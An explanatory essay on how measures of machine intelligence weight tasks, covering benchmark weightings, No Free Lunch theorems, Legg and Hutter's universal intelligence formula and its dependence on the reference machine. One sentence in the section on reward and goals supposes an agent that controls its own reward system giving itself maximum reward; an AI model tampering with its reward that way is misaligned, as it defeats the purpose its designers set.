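# Natural and value-laden measures of machine intelligence

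## Why a measure of intelligence needs a weighting of tasks

Machine intelligence is the capacity of artificial systems to do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, repairing a program or finding the way through an unfamiliar building. Researchers measure it by giving a system many tasks and recording how well it does on each. They usually combine the results into one number so that they can compare systems or track progress over the years, and this requires a rule for how much each task counts. Two people with the same test results but different rules may rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Computer scientists and philosophers have both worked on whether anything firmer than convenience can settle the choice of rule, but the question remains open.

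### Tasks, scores and weights

A task is anything a system can attempt with a result that someone can grade, such as taking an exam, playing a game or finding a fault in software. The score is that grade, here on a scale from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible result. A task weighting gives each task a weight, which is its share of the total, and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is the weighted average, which is the sum of each score multiplied by its task's weight. For three tasks, this is $w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + w_3s_3$.

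Suppose that systems A and B have both attempted three tasks.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

B leads when the tasks count equally, and A leads comfortably when task 1 counts for three fifths. A much smaller shift is enough to put A ahead. If tasks 2 and 3 keep equal weights, A overtakes B once the weight of task 1 rises from 0.333 past about 0.385. But no weighting could put a system with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 ahead of A, because it doesn't beat A on any task.

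Such reversals occur among real systems. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models change register when a prompt asks them to, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2 first under its published scoring rule but Gemma-3-27B first when only one of its component measures counts. The same four models take the top four places under every combined rule tested. The order of the top three depends on the weights, but their margins of error overlap heavily. *SQBench* (2026) gives AI agents 220 workplace tasks in three layers. Replacing the benchmark's own layer weights with equal ones left nine of the top ten configurations in the top ten but changed the order in the middle of the table.

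A benchmark can also weight tasks implicitly through the way it puts their results on a common scale. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index of language models that includes a test of office work scored in Elo ratings, the relative ratings used in chess. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and gives the result a 15% weight in the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of every difference in rating, much as doubling the test's weight would.

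The averaging rule is also a choice, and it can change the total even when the weights stay the same. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from research on human test scores and gives each 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores those results with, among other rules, geometric means, which multiply scores together, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. Since a single zero would make the result zero, the method replaces zeros with one millionth. With equal weights, GPT-5's score then works out at about 15%. If zeros were replaced with one thousandth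 instead, it would be about 31%.

### When every possible problem counts the same

Weighting all possible problems equally does not avoid the difficulty, because any two methods then have the same average score. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for search, in which a method looks for a good value of an unknown function by trying one input after another.

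A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Three boxes stand in a row, and each holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible arrangements. A method may open two boxes, and its score is the number of prizes it finds. Both methods in the table open the left-hand box first. Cluster suits a world in which neighbouring boxes tend to have the same contents, so it opens the middle box after finding a prize and the right-hand box after finding none. Contrary opens the right-hand box after a prize and the middle box otherwise.

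| Arrangement | Prizes found by Cluster | Prizes found by Contrary |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Cluster does better on 001 and 110, and Contrary does better on 010 and 101, so the two methods tie overall. A cleverer method would do no better, because whatever the opened boxes contained, exactly half of the arrangements still possible have a prize in any given unopened box. It therefore makes no difference which box is opened next. Rules for guessing are also equally good. If someone opens two boxes and then has to say what the third contains, any rule will be right for four of the eight arrangements.

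The general theorem rests on the same fact. A finite set of inputs $X$ and a finite set of values $Y$ allow $|Y|^{|X|}$ different functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the theorem as follows. If all these functions are equally likely, the sequence of values that a method uncovers has the same probability distribution for every method. Any score that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for every method. Averaged over all the functions, a method that climbs towards high values is no better at finding a maximum than one that heads downhill. The theorem counts only inputs a method has not tried before and ignores computing time, so a method can still be slow or waste effort repeating inputs.

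If every logically possible search problem gets equal weight, a carefully designed system ties with one that chooses at random and one designed to fail. Equal weights are also impossible when the set of problems is infinite. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to average over infinitely many environments, which are formal tasks that take in a system's actions and return observations and rewards. If every environment had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

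Intelligence can still be measured. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he uses the uniform distribution to show where good performance comes from, and never meant to recommend it as a picture of the world. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, a method's expected score is the average of its scores on all problems, weighted by $P(f)$. A method does well to the extent that it is, in Wolpert's word, "aligned" with these weights. Doubling the weights of 001 and 110 in the table gives Cluster an average of 1.1 prizes and Contrary an average of 0.9.

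The tie is also easy to break. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint start from a sharpened form of the theorem, in which all methods tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the inputs always produces another member. The three arrangements with exactly one prize form such a set, and both methods find two prizes in total across them. But only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets that can be formed from the eight arrangements are closed under permutation. The share becomes negligible for larger problems, and Igel and Toussaint think that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

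So almost any selection of problems will favour some methods over others, but we cannot work out which ones from this fact alone. Wolpert insists that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not help us choose a method until someone specifies how they are distributed. He adds that if we average over all possible distributions, all methods again perform equally well.

### Convenience, nature and value

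Most working benchmarks use weights chosen for convenience, either because they are simple to state or because they solve a practical problem for whoever runs the test. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth" and grant that these are "one of many possible configurations". Artificial Analysis likewise gives four categories of test 25% each. In a September update to its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put more weight on tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance, to stop them gaming the results. Preventing gaming is a good reason to weight those tests more heavily, but it is not based on what intelligence is.

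Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how someone has divided up the field. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing long-term memories and retrieving them as two of ten equally weighted abilities. Merging these two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% with no change in its answers. Below the top level, the weights are unequal anyway. Within vision, perception counts for 4% of the total score and spatial scanning for 1%.

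A weighting can also rest on value, when a task counts for more because it matters more to somebody. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which in effect weights tasks by their economic value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that this assumes other kinds of work are worth less. The line between value and convenience is not sharp, because a preference for breadth is already a view about what is worth having.

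Weights would have a justification from nature if mathematics or the physical world fixed them, so that people with quite different interests would have to accept the same ones. A measure with such weights is a natural measure. It is not obvious how a concept as loose as intelligence could have one, but physics has a good example of a scale that began as a set of rival conventions and became a natural measure.

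### How temperature got a natural scale

Early thermometers tracked heat by the expansion of a liquid. Their makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between those two points. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. Nobody could check which reading was right, because the only way to find the true temperature was to use a thermometer.

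Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem in 1772. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated how warm the mixture should be, and compared the result with the readings of various thermometers. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6 when the calculated value was 40, while the water thermometer read 19.2. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each further degree, which John Dalton did not accept. In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers did agree, even when they contained air at different densities.

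Air was now the best standard available, but it was still one substance among others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach later concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. If every definition of temperature had to rely on a fluid, Mach's conclusion would probably be final.

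In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any substance, so that no substance's properties could distort the scale. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, he complained that the air scale was still "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He turned to Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine produces from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine contains steam, air or anything else. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat yields a fixed amount of work, which is the same everywhere on the scale.

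Thomson's work on temperature is also a caution for anyone who hopes to do the same with intelligence, because removing an arbitrary ingredient did not by itself pick out a single scale. By 1854 he had another definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Neither this definition nor his 1848 one depends on mercury or air, yet they produce different scales. In modern terms, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the 1854 one. Nobody could build a perfect engine, so physicists needed further work to connect either definition with a real instrument.

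The original problem with thermometers was also milder than the problem with A and B. In the figures above, the choice of liquid affects the measured difference between two temperatures, but not which of two bodies measures as hotter, because the readings all rise together. A different task weighting can change the order of A and B.

### Program length as a candidate

In the search for a natural measure of intelligence, the ingredient that has drawn most hope is the length of computer programs. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer, given the right program. An ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory were unlimited. A program is a string of bits, 0s and 1s, so it has a definite length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, which takes its name from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal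 computer produce that object. Legg and Hutter write it as

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $x$ is the object in the form of a string, $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is the chosen computer, or reference machine.

A program that prints the twenty-digit string 01010101010101010101 can amount to "print 01 ten times", while a program that prints 01101110010100011101 probably has to contain the string itself. At this length the regular pattern saves little or nothing, because the instruction to repeat also takes up room. With a million repetitions, the program needs only about twenty bits for the number of repetitions, plus a short instruction, whereas a patternless string of two million digits needs a program of roughly two million bits. Most strings are patternless. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string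 in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The No Free Lunch theorem takes a plain average over all functions, and most of these are like the irregular string, in that the values a method has seen are no guide to the ones it hasn't. A weighting that favours short programs gives more weight to problems with a pattern to find. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods beat others on average under such a weighting, although it describes the advantage as "somewhat limited". Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, uses the same idea. It is a system's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general and which depends to some degree on the reference machine. The choice of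 machine might therefore affect the measure in the way that the choice of mercury affects a thermometer's readings.

Legg and Hutter want a natural measure of intelligence, one that is objective, does not favour any particular senses, surroundings or goals, and rests on principles too basic to change with the times. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue instead that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. They write that definitions of AGI "always depend on assumptions about what is valuable to some group of people", and so they regard the choice among them as a political and social question that no formula can settle.

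## The universal intelligence measure, which weights tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter began with definitions of intelligence that psychologists had written for people. They thought most of these could be summarized as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they defined each part of the phrase exactly. The result is a single number for any system that can act and receive information.

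### From a phrase to a formula

The agent is whatever is being tested, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. The environment is everything the agent deals with, which may be as small as a game of tic-tac-toe or as large as a world. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that the agent understands instructions, just as dog trainers use treats.

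In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins in each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins fall, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, a guess of one head is right half the time, and a guess of zero or two is right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, guessing two heads is better, and an agent can learn this by keeping count.

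In the formal version, the agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the same history. Neither definition refers to the agent's internal workings.

To score an agent in one environment, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up after 640 rounds and leads from then on. The usual solution is to multiply the reward in round $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The choice of $\gamma$ then determines which agent scores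 higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steady agent scores 0.90 whatever $\gamma$ is, while the explorer scores 0.21 if $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 0.94 if it is 0.999.

They wanted one definition of intelligence, not a different one for each value of $\gamma$. So they dropped the discount and admitted only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's score in an environment is then simply the total reward it can expect:

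$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance might bring.

The "wide range of environments" consists of every computable environment of this kind, meaning every one whose probabilities a program can calculate. A larger class would include environments with no finite description, which nobody could run as a test. Computable environments can still include random events, because a very short program can specify that heads has a probability of one half on each coin toss, even though no program can predict the tosses.

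These infinitely many environments cannot all count the same, so Legg and Hutter give environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. This is the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. The programs are written in a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of the scores:

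$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of admitted environments. If there were only three of them, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8, 0.4 and 1 in them would score 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.03, or about 0.28. Its perfect result in the third environment would contribute the least.

### The argument from Occam's razor

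The argument for giving more weight to simple environments is based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls this principle the key concept for defining and solving problems of induction, which involve predicting new observations from past ones.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the principle with a question of the sort found in intelligence tests: what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The obvious rule is that the $k$th number is $2k$, so the next is 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. It equals $2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$, whose second part is zero for the first four numbers and 48 for the fifth. With a different multiplier in front of the brackets, the next number could be anything. The first four numbers therefore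 don't determine the next one, yet people answer 10 and examiners mark it correct.

Similarly, many hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works will fit what an agent has seen so far. If intelligent agents favor the simplest hypothesis, doing so should raise their scores on a measure of intelligence. The measure must therefore give simple environments more weight.

An agent's bets only have to succeed on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the questioner shoots the player. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter attribute this to "dumb luck" and want the measure to favour the player who made the better bet.

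The number series is weaker evidence than it looks. Examiners choose series that have a simple rule, so looking for a simple rule works well in an exam. This does not show that it works well elsewhere, or that a measure for all possible agents should be built around it.

An environment's simplicity does not determine how easy it is. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a structure so complicated that it would take a long program to describe, yet every agent gets the highest reward whatever it does. Chess has short rules but is hard to play well. They consider a task difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including parts that don't affect the reward.

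Weighting tasks by simplicity runs against the common intuition that a hard task should earn more credit. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy intelligent systems need, starts from the universal intelligence formula but replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a "difficulty weight". This makes it possible to calculate a score, but it also turns the formula back into an ordinary weighted average, and somebody has to choose the weights.

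### What the weighting does

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. An environment that needs 1,000 more bits than another, the equivalent of 125 characters of ordinary computer text, gets $2^{1000}$ times less weight, or roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Because there are far more long programs than short ones, complex environments together have much more weight than any single one of them, but getting better at one complex task makes almost no difference to the score.

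Legg and Hutter use the formula to compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. They rank the learner higher because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, while the learner can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

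The formula favours learning because opposite goals have programs of almost the same length, and so get almost the same weight. If one environment rewards pressing "up", another that is about as simple rewards pressing "down". A machine that always presses "up" does well in the first and badly in the second, but a learner soon does well in both.

The simple learner also has limits. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The learner cannot discover that it should alternate because it does not relate each action to the one before, but a version that remembers two rounds can. In another environment with a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing but leads to a larger reward on the way down. Resting for two turns earns less than a fifth of what climbing and then sliding earns, but an agent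 that considers only the next reward will usually rest. Legg and Hutter therefore give an even higher rank to an agent that looks two steps ahead.

These rankings agree with common sense, but the arguments for them are informal because nobody can calculate the scores. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. The Deep Blue comparison also gives little support to simplicity weights in particular, because almost any broad test would produce the same ranking. If a test gave equal weight to chess and 99 other varied games, the learner would outscore Deep Blue overall by scoring just 0.02 more in each of the other games.

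Simplicity weights make more difference to a person's score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about the rest, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. They wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, and say that finding out would require experiments.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score on this measure. It starts by giving every computable environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, revises these weights as it observes what happens, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its top score doesn't independently support the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. If the measure used different weights, the best agent would be one that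 started with those weights.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the formula as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper limit, and says the "big crux" is that neither is computable. Legg and Hutter had already answered this point by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but defining randomness as passing a fixed list of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They thought researchers should look for better tests and keep the definition. This is a fair defence of an ideal that nobody can calculate, but it does not show that the definition should weight tasks by $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

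### Whether simplicity deserves the weight

Anyone who defends Occam's razor by saying that simple hypotheses are more often true needs to show that they are. The best-known attempt uses a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. He gave each sequence the probability that a universal computer would produce it if fed random bits. Short inputs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so sequences with short descriptions get higher probabilities. In 1978 he proved that the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities as long as the process behind the data is computable, in a fairly broad sense. The method prefers simplicity and is reliable, so preferring simplicity seems to be a reliable way to find the truth.

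Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this reasoning is circular. He relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the same as a certain class of Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis a starting weight, predicts with the weighted average of them all, and moves weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted well. If the true hypothesis is $S^*$ and its starting weight is $W(S^*)$, the predictor's total expected error, measured in bits, is at most

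$$-\log_2 W(S^*)$$

A starting weight of 1/1,024 therefore limits the total error over the infinite sequence to 10 bits, and a weight of about one in a million limits it to 20. This holds whether or not the starting weights favour simple hypotheses. Someone who began by strongly favouring the quartic formula would change their mind when the fifth number was 10, as long as they had given $2k$ some weight at the start.

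Solomonoff's predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every computable process. This design rests on the assumption that the data come from a computable process, and so does the proof of reliability. As Sterkenburg puts it, "We got out what we put in, after all." The supposed preference for simplicity amounts to an assumption of computability.

A poor choice of weights is a bigger problem for a measure of intelligence than for a method of prediction. A predictor's starting weights matter less as evidence comes in, but the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula never change. The reliability of Solomonoff's method supports, at most, including every computable environment in the formula. It doesn't determine how much each environment should count.

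In 2016 Sterkenburg left defenders of Solomonoff's predictor one argument. If every prediction method people could design has to be computable, the predictor might still be the best available, since in the long run it would do as well as any of them. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that this defense fails too, drawing on a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one that the predictor considered no more than 50% likely. The predictor never learns this sequence, although another program can compute it and get every bit right. So no computable predictor does as well as all the others. Solomonoff's predictors avoid this problem only because they are not computable, so nobody could use them. Loosening the standard of computability does not help, because a similar construction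 works at every level.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects to defending Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal to approximate. It argues that different computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions, so they lose the property that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any usable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer.

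In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions made in a wide range of environments. But they reject the premise that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true, saying they know of no "serious foundation" for it. They also consider "simplicity" vague, and ask why scientists should settle on one hypothesis when they could report what follows from every plausible one. They accept that simple models have practical advantages in machine learning, but these advantages do not require the truth to be simple.

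Hutter can answer some of this. Kolmogorov complexity is not vague, although it depends on the choice of reference machine. The formula also does not select a single hypothesis. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Hutter's guide to the field, combines Occam's razor with a principle credited to Epicurus, of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. Dominitz and Manski also argue that simple and complex things exist side by side in nature, from particles to galaxies, but this proves little, because a short program can produce a complicated result.

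Their main objection still holds, however. Whether the physical world is simple is a separate question, and even data from a known computable process do not always favour simple patterns. According to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), the simpler of two hypotheses is often more likely in such cases, but it is not rare for the more complex one to be more likely.

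A better reply for Hutter does not depend on the world being simple at all. With infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink towards zero somehow, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ shrinks about as slowly as possible. For any rival weighting $w$ that a program can calculate, there is a positive constant $c$ such that

$$2^{-K(\mu)} \ge c \cdot w(\mu)$$

for every environment $\mu$. So the formula never neglects an environment by more than a fixed factor compared with the rival. This is a good reason to call the weighting open-minded, but it doesn't settle how to rank agents, because $c$ can be extremely small and even a modest change in weights can reverse a ranking, as it did for systems A and B. Occam's razor doesn't single out the formula either. Hutter's guide says that any decreasing function of complexity would do and gives $2^{-K}$ as an example. Using $4^{-K}$ would also favour simple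 environments, only more strongly.

Dominitz and Manski question whether to average at all. They classify the formula as a Bayesian rule, which averages results, weighted by subjective probabilities. Two well-known alternatives need no probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each environment, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Each of the three rules can pick a different option, as in this made-up case with three agents and three environments.

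| Agent | Environment 1 (weight 1/2) | Environment 2 (weight 1/4) | Environment 3 (weight 1/4) | Weighted average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | **0.575** | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.3 | **0.4** |

But neither alternative can rank agents over all computable environments. One of these environments gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst result is zero. Others give a reward of 1 for a particular long series of actions and nothing otherwise. For any agent, there is some series it will almost certainly not perform, so every agent's regret can come arbitrarily close to 1. Dropping the weights therefore requires restricting the set of environments. Dominitz and Manski would accept this, since they think intelligence consists largely in specifying a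 realistic set of possibilities. They grant that this moves the vagueness to the word "realistic".

### The choices that remain

Legg and Hutter write that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Besides the weighting, the formula contains several other decisions, only some of which are free of value judgements.

Requiring environments to be computable is the least value-laden choice in the measure, because the disagreement over it concerns facts and concepts rather than what is valuable. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics is uncomputable, and that if one were found, a computable approximation would probably still work in most situations. Sterkenburg sees little reason to treat computability as a limit on the world, and finds it more natural to treat it as a limit on what people can calculate.

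The treatment of time is harder to classify. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, compare two agents in an environment that rewards choosing 1 over 0. The first always chooses at random. The second chooses 0 for 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and then chooses at random. They say that which agent is better depends on whether one cares about the short, medium or long run. Limiting the total reward to 1 doesn't remove this dependence. If the reward for choosing 1 halves every round, the first agent's expected total is 0.5 and the second's is almost nothing. If the reward is spread evenly over the first 5,000 rounds, the first agent's expected total is still 0.5, but the second's is 0.98.

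The formula includes both reward schedules and gives more weight to the one with the shorter program, so the balance between early and late success doesn't depend on anyone's impatience. But whether someone prefers quick or eventual success normally depends on what they want, and the simplicity of a reward schedule seems irrelevant to that. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, also objects that a limit on total reward is unrealistic. A commenter replies that without a limit, the formula might have to compare infinities.

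Legg and Hutter also chose to ignore how much computing an agent does. Other definitions, including Ray Kurzweil's and Pei Wang's, make the use of limited resources part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They are relying on how people use the word "intelligent". Someone paying for the computing might reasonably want a different measure, and Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is an important goal of AI research.

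The decisions about reward and goals have the most to do with value. Legg and Hutter grant that reward is an interpretation somebody or something puts on the state of the world, not a feature of the universe itself. They think the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and assigns rewards. The agent could not control this system, or it would give itself the maximum reward. For convenience, they make the goal part of the environment, so a single program length covers both, and a complicated goal lowers a task's weight just as a complicated world does.

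A comment on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to measure success relative to one distribution over goals and another over environments. People could then base the first on what they want and the second on what the world is like.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives human interests no special weight. Alternating between "up" and "down" counts for vastly more than curing a disease, because describing a patient takes a very long program. Curing the patient and making the patient worse count for about the same, since reversing a goal adds only a few bits. This impartiality is deliberate, and it makes the formula a candidate for a natural measure. But Legg and Hutter also recommend the measure because a high-scoring machine would be powerful and adaptable and have "many potential uses", which is a judgement about what is worth building.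 The formula gives little weight to most of the uses people have in mind, though, because they involve hospitals, languages and other things that take many bits to describe.

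## How the choice of computer changes the simplicity weighting

Legg and Hutter's formula requires a reference machine. An environment with a short program on one universal computer may need a longer program on another, which gives it less weight. According to Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter thought one could simply pick a machine, because a standard theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between any two. They warned that the choice could affect how agents compare, but the effect can be far larger than their warning suggests.

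### The invariance theorem

The theorem rests on the fact that universal computers can imitate one another. Let $U$ and $V$ be two of them, and let $K_U(V)$ be the length in bits of the shortest translator, a piece of code that makes $U$ treat whatever follows exactly as $V$ would. Then for any object $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_U(V) + K_V(x)$$

The formula holds because putting the translator in front of the shortest program that produces $x$ on $V$ gives a program that produces $x$ on $U$. The length of this new program is the right-hand side, so the shortest program on $U$ can't be longer. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than $c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of the longer translator and is the same for every object.

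This bound is enough for very long objects. If $c$ is 500 bits and a string has a complexity of a million bits, the choice of machine changes the complexity by at most 0.05%. The bound is also enough for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine can therefore add only a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

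Small differences in complexity matter in a weighting because complexity appears in the exponent. If an environment's complexity differs by $c$ bits between two machines, its weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ differs by a factor of $2^c$, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits and about a million for 20. Suppose environment P needs 5 bits and environment Q needs 12 on one machine, and the figures are swapped on another. Agent A scores 0.9 in P and 0.1 in Q, while agent B scores 0.1 in P and 0.9 in Q. On the first machine, these two environments contribute over eight times as much to A's total as to B's, and on the second the reverse is true. A difference of seven bits, less than one character of ordinary computer text, can therefore change which of two agents is rated more intelligent.

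### Machines with a favourite environment

The constant $c$ is fixed for any given pair of machines, but there is no limit to how large it can be across pairs. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates this with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no short program for the string, so the chance of producing it from random input is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Suppose the computer is modified to print the string when the program is a single 0. When the program begins with 1, the modified machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as before. It is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer on it, yet it produces the million-digit string at least half the time.

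Hibbard uses the same trick on the intelligence measure. Choose any environment and any small number $\varepsilon$, and build a machine with three rules:

- The program 1 runs the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between 1 and $n$ zeros and then a 1 never finishes.
- A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros runs whatever follows as an ordinary machine would.

The chosen environment has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment's program starts with at least $n+1$ useless zeros, so the other environments together weigh less than $\varepsilon$ if $2^{-n}$ is below $\varepsilon$. An agent's intelligence is then half its score in the chosen environment, to within $\varepsilon$.

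If $n$ is 7 and the chosen environment is chess, this machine reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking of a simple learner above Deep Blue. If Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess, it scores at least 0.45 overall. A learner that earns nothing at chess scores less than 0.01, however well it does at everything else. Hibbard concludes that the measure needs some constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased.

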